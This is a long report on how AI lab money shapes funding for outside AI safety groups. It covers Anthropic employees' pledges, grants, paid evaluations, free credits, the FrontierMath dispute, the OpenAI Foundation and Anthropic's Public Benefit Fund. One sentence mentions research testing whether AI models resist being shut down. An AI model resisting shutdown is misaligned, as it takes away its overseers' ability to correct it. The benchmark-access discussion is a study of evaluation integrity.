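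Anthropic's donors have an unusual reason to hurry. Many think AI will transform the world within a few years, and a gift meant to influence how that happens loses most of its value if it comes afterwards. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, told the Associated Press that people who work in AI "are giving now".

But the same belief can also be a reason to wait. In early 2026, buyers reportedly struggled to find Anthropic employees willing to sell their shares, because many thought the company would be worth much more. A donor who expects the share price to double within a year expects to be able to give twice as much by waiting. That makes sense if the nonprofit could do as much with $2 million next year as with $1 million now, but not if the work must happen before a particular law passes or model comes out. Outsiders can't tell whether a donor who hasn't given yet is waiting or has lost interest.

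Other donors have already changed their plans in anticipation of these donations. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio argued in December 2025 that if a lot of money would soon reach the charities he supports, his own donations would do more good before it arrived, and said he would probably time them accordingly. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work later. The pledges can therefore shift money between causes before Anthropic's staff donate.

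Some nonprofits may struggle to use the money. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing for growth, including arranging a supply of cheap phones for people who need one to receive payments. AI safety groups mostly need experienced researchers and managers, who are hard to hire in large numbers even with more money.

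### Which causes the donors favour

Anthropic's donors support several causes, including AI safety, and no published figure shows how much of the pledged money will go to AI safety. The best clues are the founders' statements, employees' ties to effective altruism and which organisations are preparing for donations.

Dario Amodei has mostly presented the founders' pledge as a response to inequality. In his essay, he argued that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to address its economic effects. He praised the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV abroad, for saving tens of millions of lives. KSL reported that, according to the US Treasury Secretary, at least one co-founder will also give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. None of these causes is AI safety in the usual sense.

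Employees' links to effective altruism suggest a somewhat different list. The movement's main causes include global health, animal welfare and AI safety. Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and the Anthropic philosopher Amanda Askell have all signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. According to Transformer, dozens or even hundreds of their colleagues have probably done the same. But a donor who followed effective altruist advice closely could give everything to GiveWell's top charities, which pay for things like malaria medicine and bed nets, and nothing to AI work.

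Advisers may matter more than the donors' initial preferences, because staff with demanding jobs have little time to research charities. Besides Coefficient Giving, donors interested in AI safety can seek advice from Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project. Cameron Meyer Shorb of the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, has met a couple of Anthropic employees, but he told the Associated Press that his relationships with the advisers may be more important. He expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy.

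Anthropic's employees could become AI safety's main funders even if they gave most of their money to other causes. Employee pledges and matches together come to about $66 billion at the listing price. If 1% went to AI safety, the field would receive about $660 million, near the top of the rough range for what all donors gave it in 2024. If 10% did, and donors paid out a fifth of that in the first year, AI safety groups would receive about $1.3 billion that year, more than the $1 billion that Coefficient has forecast for 2026. These figures exclude the founders' pledges.

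Employees also give to politics, and this money is easier to trace because candidates must disclose their donors. By March 2026 they had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four politicians, including Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California, both known for backing AI safety laws. These gifts must come from employees' personal funds, since US charities may not support candidates.

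Much less is known about giving by staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined, according to Transformer. This fits the view that Anthropic attracts more people with effective altruist concerns, but they are a tiny part of its workforce, and three of them were recruiters.

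Google DeepMind pays its staff partly in shares of its parent company, Alphabet. These have traded publicly for two decades, so staff can sell or donate them without waiting for a listing. Alphabet also earns most of its money from advertising and other businesses, so a setback for its AI models would reduce a donor's wealth less than a similar setback at Anthropic, where the value of employees' shares depends almost entirely on the company's AI models.

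### Whether owning shares sways judgement

Anthropic employees who donate to AI safety are deciding which groups should examine their industry, and they hold shares in one of its largest companies. Some people in the field think that, even if the donors mean well, owning these shares will distort their choices.

In recent writing explaining the Responsible Scaling Policy, which he helped write, Holden Karnofsky argued for approaches that help companies do more to reduce risk without slowing them down. Critics saw this as motivated reasoning, a conclusion he reached partly because he would like it to be true. Karnofsky sold some of his own Anthropic shares in April, and his conclusion would suit any shareholder. But someone with no shares could also reach it, for instance by reasoning that if a careful lab slowed down alone, less careful rivals would overtake it. His finances cannot show whether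 the argument is wrong, so it has to be judged on its merits.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour groups whose work suits them. Employees no longer profit from shares they have given away, but the match can increase the total amount of money that depends on the share price. The employee in the earlier example began with 10,000 shares. After giving away 2,500, she owns 7,500, and her charitable account holds another 10,000. If the price falls by $10, she loses $75,000 and the account loses $100,000.

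After donating, an employee who cares only about her own wealth has less reason to protect the share price, but one who cares as much about her charities as about herself has more, because the number of shares that matter to her has risen from 10,000 to 17,500. The match therefore strengthens this incentive most for generous employees, who are also the most likely to fund safety work.

As with Moskovitz and Tuna, an employee who fears an AI catastrophe should be willing to accept a smaller charitable account to help prevent it. But the choice is seldom that clear. A donor usually has to compare two promising groups under great uncertainty, and she would find it hard to notice a slight preference for the one that causes her employer less trouble.

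Wenar told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic staff using their money to improve their own industry, because they understand it better than anyone. He also warned that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. An employee can reduce the financial conflict by asking her sponsor to sell the donated shares as soon as the lock-up ends, but she would still be tied to the company through her job, her colleagues and any shares she kept.

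Donating can also give employees a say in Anthropic's affairs. At the listing, the company authorised a class of stock for employees other than the founders, which has no financial value but carries votes on certain limited matters. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, each employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, and the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The employees with the most charitable money to direct will therefore often have the most votes. This may give safety-minded staff more power inside Anthropic. Some major donors to outside safety organisations will also share responsibility for the company's decisions, so criticism of those decisions would partly be criticism of those donors.

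The political donations are some evidence that employees will give money to support rules that constrain their industry. They are a weak test of whether employees will oppose Anthropic, because the company has given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which also backs Bores. Gifts to groups that want Anthropic to stop developing more powerful models would be a stronger test. Transformer expects groups such as PauseAI to receive little of the money. Any gifts they receive through donor-advised funds might not become public.

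## Grants, contracts and free model use from the labs

The labs also support outside safety organisations directly, with cash, paid work and free use of their models. Most of these sums are small compared with the fortunes of the labs' shareholders. But a nonprofit that takes a contract or free credits from Anthropic has to stay on good enough terms with the company to get more, whereas one that receives a gift from an Anthropic employee may never deal with the company.

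Control and disclosure depend on the form the support takes:

| Form of support | Who chooses the recipient | What the lab can withdraw | What the public usually learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | The lab's staff, or the managers of a pooled fund | Future rounds, and sometimes later instalments | The programme's size and often the recipients |
| Evaluation contract | The lab | The next contract | That the test happened, but rarely the fee |
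| Commissioned benchmark | The lab | Later orders | Whatever the contract allows the maker to disclose |
| Free credits or computing time | The lab or cloud company | Credits not yet used | Little, unless the recipient reports them |
| Gift to an advocacy group | The lab's leadership | The next gift | Little, unless the lab or the group announces it |

### Research grants and pooled funds

In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Universities, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on the same problem inside the company, ran the programme. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, leaving grantees without an obvious contact for further funding.

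A lab has less say over individual grants if it pays into a fund that someone else runs. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced its AI Safety Fund for research on the labs' models. The fund had more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn. An independent nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed it at first. The Forum itself took over when Meridian closed in 2025.

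The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, keeps more distance between the labs and the grantees. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million from several governments, philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic. By February 2026 the total was £27 million, of which OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million, or about 21%. OpenAI said its money would pay for more of the projects the Institute had already vetted and would not affect the selection. A grantee who criticises OpenAI therefore has little reason to fear losing the grant. The Institute itself is less independent of the labs, because it relies on their cooperation to test models before release.

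Amazon's cloud business offered the same project up to £5 million in free computing time. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, with 14.6% of the company after the listing, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A researcher who accepts only the computing time still receives support from a company with a large stake in a frontier lab.

The two pooled funds total roughly $46 million, including money from governments and philanthropists. Coefficient Giving committed more than seven times that amount in August 2026 alone.

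### Paid evaluations

In 2023 Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to help test whether its Claude models could assist in making a biological weapon. Specialists spent more than 150 hours probing the models. In July, Anthropic reported that the models sometimes gave expert-level information, and that without safeguards such systems could make misuse easier within two or three years. Neither company published the fee.

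The result was unflattering, so a paid evaluator does not always give its client good news. Anthropic had reasons to want an honest answer, since it would have to face the consequences of releasing a dangerous model. It also campaigns for rules on AI, and evidence of danger supports that campaign. It would be harder for a paid evaluator to report a finding that delays a release the lab has already promised to customers.

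The lab chooses which evaluator to hire and what to let it test, and usually sees the results first. It may also have the right to approve what the evaluator publishes. Credit rating agencies work under a similar arrangement, in which the company issuing a bond pays for its rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could approach several agencies and hire the one offering the best rating. Similarly, a lab can choose an evaluator with less strict methods, even if every evaluator reports its findings honestly.

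Without knowing the fee, readers cannot tell whether a contract provides 2% or 60% of an evaluator's income. Having several clients helps, since an evaluator that gets 15% of its income from each of four labs can survive losing one. But it would still have reason to avoid a method that all four disliked.

### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Commissioned benchmarks raise the same problems, and the best-documented dispute concerns Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. In November 2024, Epoch published FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for comparing models) of original mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and some problems would take a specialist days to solve. The best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Epoch did not mention in its paper that OpenAI had paid for the work.

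OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch. It owned them and, unlike rival labs, had access to most of the questions and solutions. The contract barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding or its access to the problems. The price is still not public.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The arrangement drew wide attention only in January 2025, when a contractor on the project wrote on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had not known about it. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly told her they had been unaware of OpenAI's exclusive access. Most were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

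Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. He wrote that it had been unable to disclose the partnership until around the launch of o3, and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told some contributors that a lab was providing money, but it had not done so consistently and had not named the lab. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

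OpenAI has another advantage that a promise not to train on the problems doesn't remove. A lab makes many trial versions of a model during development. If it can run each one on the benchmark and keep the best scorer, its final score will tend to be higher than that of an equally good rival without that access.

Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they agreed to take part, and to disclose both publicly. It also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model does much better on the problems its maker has solutions for than on these 50, it has probably benefited from the access.

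That check was not ready when OpenAI announced its 25% score. In April 2025, Epoch's own test gave the released version of o3 about 10%. But OpenAI had used an earlier version with more computing power, and the problem set had since changed, so the gap doesn't show that the first score was false. Later evidence favours OpenAI. On a harder set of FrontierMath problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 whose solutions Epoch had withheld and only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had full access to, whereas cheating would have produced the opposite pattern.

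Because of the contract, contributors had no chance to refuse, and readers had to judge o3's score without knowing who owned the test. Nobody has shown that Epoch made the problems easier or reported a result dishonestly to please OpenAI.

### What free model use is worth

Researchers usually test a model through its API, which lets their software send it requests. The lab charges by the token, which averages about three-quarters of an English word, and can give researchers credits to cover these charges. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits per project. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) was advertising up to $50,000 over six months for research on rare genetic diseases.

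Testing AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, uses a lot of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute has allowed models up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network. Suppose a small evaluator has 20 tests of that length and runs each ten times. It needs 20 billion tokens for each model. If 98% of them are input (text the model reads) and 2% are output (text it writes), the bill at the February 2026 price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would be:

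- 19.6 billion input tokens at $5 per million, or $98,000
- 0.4 billion output tokens at $25 per million, or $10,000

The total is $108,000 per model. Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price for text that the model has recently processed, and agents process their earlier steps repeatedly. If that discount covered 90% of the input, the total would fall to about $30,000. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, cost five times as much per token, so the same tests would cost between $150,000 and $540,000.

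A $1,000 credit would cover about 3% of the smallest of these bills. An evaluator that tested six models a year at the Opus price would need between $180,000 and $650,000 in credits, and the same amount in cash could pay for at least one researcher. Large credits are therefore a serious subsidy for a group with a budget of $1 million to $2 million, though they probably cost the lab well below the list price.

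Evaluators that accept credits but refuse cash, as METR has done, can argue that credits are a research input rather than payment. Credits can't cover rent or salaries and can only be used to examine the lab's own product. If labs charged researchers to find a model's faults, they would also earn money from being tested, and poorer groups would do less testing.

The argument holds best for a group that could not otherwise have run the tests. It is weaker if the group would have bought the tokens anyway, because $30,000 in credits then frees $30,000 for salaries, just as a cash grant would.

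In either case the lab can withdraw its support. Labs sometimes cut off access when they think it serves their interests. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude over a breach of its terms, but said it would still allow safety testing. Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), argued that fear of losing an account discourages independent researchers from testing models. They also warned that companies' own access programmes can favour researchers who share the companies' views. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting their proposal that companies promise not to suspend or sue good-faith testers.

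The harm from losing a lab's support depends on how much of it a donor could replace. If the model is on public sale, a donor could replace nearly all of it. A foundation could pay the $30,000, and the evaluator could carry on unless the lab closed its account. But no foundation can buy access to an unreleased model or a version without the usual safety filters, because the lab doesn't sell them. Even an evaluator that pays full price for every token depends on the lab for that access, and this dependence is stronger than dependence on the subsidy.

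Credits can also affect what a group studies. Claude credits work only with Claude, so a group with generous credits from one lab and none from another will tend to test the first lab's models more. The second lab could then face less scrutiny.

Anthropic also gives credits to nonprofits outside AI safety. Its $150 million Claude Corps, announced in June 2026, will place 1,000 fellows, trained to use Claude, in nonprofits for a year. Gamboa (2026), in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*, reports that at least 400 host organisations will each get $10,000 and free credits. With exactly 400 hosts, the cash grants would total $4 million, under 3% of the $150 million. The hosts include StriveTogether, which works on young people's economic opportunities. Such a group has no role in checking Anthropic's models, so the credits create no conflict of interest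 in that work, but the group may have systems built around Claude when the free use ends.

### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic has given more to one advocacy group than OpenAI and Schmidt put into their whole 2023 grant programme. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced $20 million for Public First Action, a policy group that presses for AI safeguards, and on 21 July it announced another $20 million. Public First Action did not have to name Anthropic as a donor. The amounts are public because Anthropic chose to publish them.

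In February Anthropic described a group whose priorities closely matched its own. Both wanted limits on chip exports, targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and more openness from labs about how they manage risks. They also opposed any federal override of state AI laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. Anthropic said few organised efforts supported such policies, while "vast resources" had gone to their opponents. The best-known opponent, the political committee Leading the Future, had raised more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

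By July, Anthropic thought openness was not enough. It wanted governments to be able to check labs' safety claims, fine companies and block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. These rules would burden Anthropic as well as its rivals, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it was simply buying favourable laws. Other parts of the programme would help it commercially. Export limits hold back Chinese competitors, and so would action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a model on a better one's answers. Anthropic denied that the February policies were for its own benefit and said effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself.

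Anthropic barred Public First Action from using either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The condition applies only to the $40 million, so the gifts could still free up other money for elections. For example, a group that had planned to spend $10 million of unrestricted donations on public education could use a restricted gift for that instead and spend the $10 million on elections. Public First Action does fund political committees. Whether Anthropic's gifts made that easier depends on what the group's budget would have been without them, which is not public.

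Anthropic cannot simply take back money that Public First Action has spent, but it can decline to give a third time. If no other donor gave on the same scale, the group might hesitate to back a rule that Anthropic opposed. So far the two have publicly supported much the same policies. This seems to be more because Anthropic chose a group founded to promote policies it already supported than because its money influenced the group.

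### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could make far larger grants. This nonprofit controls OpenAI and received a 26% stake in the company when it restructured in October 2025. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* puts the stake's value at the time at about $130 billion, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment. The OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health, including cures for diseases, and to AI resilience, which means preparing society for the risks of AI. It set no deadline and did not say how it would divide the money.

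In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, which is less than 1% of the value of its stake in OpenAI. Boston 25 News describes the plan as a commitment to build up the Foundation's grantmaking. A private foundation with $130 billion in shares would have to spend around $6.5 billion a year, but OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as a public charity, and public charities have no such minimum.

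In December 2025 the Foundation made its first large round of grants, giving $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits, mainly community groups. The average grant was about $195,000. In March it published plans for AI resilience that include biosecurity, children's safety and the safety of AI models, but it gave no figure for outside safety organisations. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project is therefore a better indication of what such organisations have received than the $25 billion headline figure.

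The people who decide on the grants have close ties to OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, took charge of the resilience programme. When OpenAI restructured, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. A group seeking money to investigate OpenAI would be applying to an organisation led largely by OpenAI's directors. The Foundation's public tax return will show who got its larger domestic grants, but the return covering 2026 may not appear until late 2027.

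### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026. Anthropic owns the fund outright, whereas the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing valuation, subject to stockholder approval.

The board may add another 2% of the shares each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline. The company had not disclosed that baseline in October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, the board could first add shares at $2.25 trillion, and the fund's 7% would then be worth $157.5 billion. If the board added those shares, a 50% rise in Anthropic's value would more than double the value of the fund, a larger proportional gain than an ordinary shareholder would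 get.

It is unclear whether stockholders have approved the plan. Three days before the listing, Ortutay (2026) still described the 5% as a pledge in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, although some November estimates of Anthropic-linked giving counted the shares as already in the fund. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press in October that the announcement was "more of an intention to do things in the future", Boston 25 News reports.

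Anthropic also hasn't said who will run the fund, though it promised details of the governance in the coming months. The fund is an LLC, which its owner controls by default, so Anthropic's board will have authority over it unless the company appoints independent managers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders control the vote for the other three, as Zinner explains. The majority elected by the trust might restrain directors who wanted to use the fund for the company's advantage, but the trust also has a part in running Anthropic. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent committees.

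Anthropic says it chose an LLC so that it could combine different kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to people. A charity could not easily make some of those payments. But with an LLC, "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary", Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told The New Indian Express. Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities. Gamboa reports that Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies had objected in June to AI companies defining their own charitable duties, which she thinks the public should define.

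Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. The rule does not cover the company's other money, so Anthropic could still make another gift like those to Public First Action.

Outside safety organisations may get little from the fund. Anthropic wrote that its safety research brings public benefit and commercial value, and so belongs inside the company. Anthropic's main example of what the fund might do is helping workers who lose out to AI. Even so, 1% of the initial stake would be $750 million, three-quarters of what Coefficient has forecast for its AI grants in 2026. If some of that money went to an evaluator testing Claude, Anthropic's directors would oversee both the model's release and the fund paying for the test.

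## Which groups receive the money, and why

Safety organisations outside the labs disagree about whether anyone should build frontier AI. Some try to make it safer through testing, technical research or regulation, because they expect labs to build it anyway. Others, such as PauseAI, want governments to halt its development. Groups that accept frontier development get far more money from donors who own lab shares, and people disagree about why.

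### How a field can change when nobody changes their mind

In a hypothetical field of ten equally capable groups, five accept frontier development as long as labs adopt safeguards, and five want it halted. A donor who owns no lab shares gives each group $1 million. A second donor, whose wealth comes from lab shares, then gives $90 million to the five groups that accept development and nothing to the rest.

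| | Groups that accept development | Groups that want a halt | Share going to a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the $90 million | $5 million | $5 million | 50% |
| After the $90 million | $95 million | $5 million | 5% |

The groups that want a halt have as much money as before and can keep all their staff. But if a researcher costs $200,000 a year, the field has gone from 25 people on each side to 25 who want a halt and 475 on the other side. A journalist who phones one of them at random now has a one in twenty chance of reaching someone who wants a halt, down from one in two. A survey of the field would show a near-consensus. Some of the 450 new staff might have preferred to campaign for a halt, but the new jobs were at the other groups.

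This is purely a selection effect. All ten groups believe what they believed before, and an investigator who read all their emails would find no sign of pressure from the donor.

A rising share price can have a similar effect before anyone makes a grant. Suppose that in 2021 Anna and Ben are equally worried about AI, and each has set aside $1 million for charity. Anna thinks a cautious lab would do more good than harm, so she buys its shares. Ben thinks nobody should build frontier AI, so he buys an index fund. If the lab's shares rise a hundredfold and the index doubles, Anna has $100 million to give and Ben has $2 million. The donor who favors a cautious lab now holds 98% of their combined money, although neither of them was trying to get rich. Employee shares have a similar effect, because people who think nobody should build frontier AI seldom take jobs at Anthropic and so seldom receive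 its shares.

### Interest and shared concern

The donor who gave $90 million may have feared that a halt would make her shares worthless, or she may have believed that a halt would fail, perhaps because only careful labs would obey it. Her grants and their effect on the field would be the same in either case.

Her motive matters in deciding what to do. Selling her shares should change her giving if she is trying to protect their value. But if she is acting on a belief, she could sell every share and keep funding the same five groups, and the groups that want a halt would need to find other donors.

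The dates support the shared-concern explanation, in which donors' concern about AI safety came before their financial ties. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding AI safety before Anthropic existed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with about $2 million originally donated by Jaan Tallinn. He led Anthropic's first large funding round two years later, so that investment cannot explain why he started giving.

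The same worry could also explain why these donors bought shares. In 2021, someone who expected AI to become powerful and dangerous might have invested in a lab that promised caution to gain some influence over it, to help it compete with more reckless rivals, and to have more to give if AI advanced quickly. The same person also had obvious reasons to fund safety research. So the largest safety donors might well own lab shares even if the shares had no effect on their giving.

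Transformer expects little of the money from Anthropic's shares to go to groups that want a halt or to groups that push for less regulation, such as the Abundance Institute. A shareholder who cared only about the share price should find the groups pushing for less regulation attractive. If Transformer is right, financial interest is not the main factor in where the money goes, though it could still affect a close decision between two safety groups.

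The dates are less useful for judging what has happened since 2021. A donor may have started giving out of concern and then, over five years of owning shares, become slightly more willing to believe that a halt is impractical. She would be sincere both times, so her sincerity would not show whether owning the shares had influenced her.

### Tests that could separate the two

Interest and belief predict different things when a donor's holdings change, or when donors with similar worries have different holdings.

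| Comparison | If shares drive the giving | If belief drives the giving |
|---|---|---|
| One donor before and after buying a stake | Support for groups that want a halt falls | Support stays about the same |
| Donors with similar worries, with and without shares | Those without shares give more to groups that want a halt | Both give about the same |
| One donor before and after selling a stake | Support for groups that want a halt rises | Support stays about the same |

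All of these comparisons are less reliable than they look. A donor's views can change for good reasons in the years around a purchase, because AI is changing. It is also hard to decide which donors have similar worries. If the comparison includes only people who think a halt would fail, none of them will fund one, whatever they own. A fairer comparison would match donors by their pre-2021 views of how dangerous AI was, then look at what they fund now.

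Grant databases also leave out refusals. A group may be missing because the funder turned it down, because it never applied, or because it already had enough money. Outsiders usually learn of a refusal only if the applicant talks about it.

### Tallinn's grants to groups that want a halt

The table gives the main public evidence on how Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the grantmaker Moskovitz funds have treated four groups that now campaign for a pause or halt.

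| Group | Tallinn | Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy or Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $1.6 million offered in 2025, most of it as matching funds | About $7.7 million in 2020, before MIRI campaigned for a halt |
| Future of Life Institute | Co-founded it | About $1.2 million in 2015, for technical research |
| PauseAI Global | About $1 million in 2026 | $480,000 in 2026, from Moskovitz |
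| PauseAI US | Probably part of a start-up grant | Declined to explore pause advocacy in 2023, according to the group's director |

Tallinn's money probably helped start PauseAI US. Its founder, Holly Elmore, wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that she received a personal grant from Lightspeed Grants. Tallinn was the largest funder of Lightspeed's 2023 round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

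MIRI is an older group that now wants an international agreement to stop the development of AI systems smarter than people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended that Tallinn give it $1,607,000. MIRI had been awarded $215,000 of this early in the process, and could claim the other $1,392,000 only by raising the same amount from other donors by the end of the year. The full sum would be about 5.5% of the roughly $29 million that *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts as the round's allocation to AI.

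Two of the six advisers Tallinn chose for the round's main panel, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI and think nobody should be doing what Anthropic does. They helped decide where his money went but did not simply fund themselves. The main panel recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, and the rest of MIRI's money in the round came from a separate panel of three. The fund's procedure favours groups that at least one adviser is excited about over groups that everyone finds acceptable, which probably helps applicants with unpopular strategies.

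In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's annual round. The fund lists two recommended amounts, $1,017,000 and $480,000, for PauseAI Global, the movement's international organisation. It doesn't label them by donor, but the order of the donors' names suggests that the first, larger amount is Tallinn's. The matching pledges support this reading, because Tallinn offered them in 2025 and they appear only beside the first amount in the 2026 grants that the two donors shared.

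On this reading, Tallinn's recommended grants for the round total about $34 million, including matching pledges. PauseAI Global's grant was the seventh largest of more than 100. Together with $38,000 for PauseAI's German branch, it made up about 3% of the total. METR, the third-party evaluator, was offered roughly twice as much as PauseAI Global, but about two-thirds of METR's amount depended on matching donations.

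The grants described here all came after Tallinn invested in Anthropic, and the largest came after his shares had risen enormously in value. One would expect the opposite from a donor protecting his stake.

This evidence is still imperfect. PauseAI did not exist before 2023, so nobody can compare his support for it before and after he invested. He might also have given more if he had owned no shares. The results partly reflect his advisers' views, though he has the final say. A donor who thinks a halt is very unlikely also risks little of his stake by paying people to ask for one.

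### Elmore's charge against Coefficient Giving

The case against Coefficient rests mainly on Elmore's account of one exchange. She writes in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* (2025) that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" for refusing to explore a pause as a policy or an advocacy cause. She says she now knows it did so "because they serve Anthropic's interests". In a later comment, she adds that Open Philanthropy wanted Anthropic to win. She doesn't repeat the reasons it gave, so readers can't judge whether they were nonsensical, and she offers no document or witness as evidence of Open Philanthropy's motive.

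The refusal probably reflects a judgement about PauseAI US's work, whatever shaped that judgement, rather than the cost of funding it. The group had three staff and a projected annual budget of $440,000 when she wrote, and she hoped to raise $1 million for 2026. That $1 million is about 0.1% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in the same year.

Transformer repeated the charge in March 2026. The article included a statement from Coefficient about working with other donors, but the statement did not mention Elmore. Coefficient has said in general terms that it turns down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets, which could explain almost any refusal.

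Commenters on Elmore's post offered other explanations. One pointed out that a rejection looks the same to the applicant whether the funder strongly opposes the group or the group fell just short of its standard. Another thought most of the disagreement was about facts: how well a pause movement would work, how the public would respond and how much useful safety research people can do inside labs.

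In her own replies, Elmore says that people in effective altruism dismiss a pause because they fear losing their access to the AI industry and their reputation within it. She also thinks they favour technical research because they trained for it and it carries the most status. These motives could apply to Open Philanthropy's staff even if Good Ventures had never owned a share in Anthropic.

Careers create another link. When Joe Carlsmith, a former Open Philanthropy researcher, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, Elmore responded "Sellout", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*. A grantmaker might favour Anthropic's strategy because of friendships or job prospects, or because they agree with it. Elmore could therefore be right about whom the decision helped but wrong about the role of money.

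Open Philanthropy's earlier grants don't show that it would have paid for pause advocacy before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. It funded the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and MIRI until at least 2020, and it turned Elmore away in 2023, so the timing fits her story. But the 2015 grant paid for technical research, MIRI was then mainly doing mathematical work on how to make advanced AI safe, and neither group was campaigning for a halt. Open Philanthropy had also expressed strong reservations about MIRI's research as early as 2016, well before Anthropic existed.

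Moskovitz's apparent $480,000 for PauseAI Global is harder to reconcile with her charge. He provides most of Coefficient's money, and he seems to have supported another part of the same movement after different advisers assessed it. His largest amount in the round, about $3 million, was for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, the forum where the FrontierMath dispute became public. He also seems to have given nearly $1.4 million to Palisade Research, which has tested whether AI models resist being shut down.

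If Moskovitz's shares had kept money from PauseAI, changing the advisers should have made little difference. The 2026 grant therefore suggests that the views of Coefficient's staff matter more than his shares. But the comparison is loose, because PauseAI Global and PauseAI US are separate organisations and the two decisions were three years apart. The grant was also small. It was less than 2% of the roughly $29 million Moskovitz seems to have given in the round, and equal to about 0.05% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

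### Donors without lab shares

Elmore says the funders of PauseAI US include the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Institute got most of its money from a 2021 cryptocurrency donation by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Its budget therefore doesn't depend much on a frontier lab's value, and it funds groups that want a halt, as the interest explanation predicts. But the Institute itself campaigns for a pause, so it would probably support PauseAI US even if it held lab shares.

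Individual donors are more informative when they share Coefficient's worries about AI but not its investments. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), by one such donor, argues that AI is the most important threat to humanity's survival and that technical research will quite possibly fail to make it safe in time. It concludes that advocacy for rules to pause or slow AI development is the most promising thing to fund. Fear of AI therefore does not by itself lead donors to the kind of work Coefficient mostly funds.

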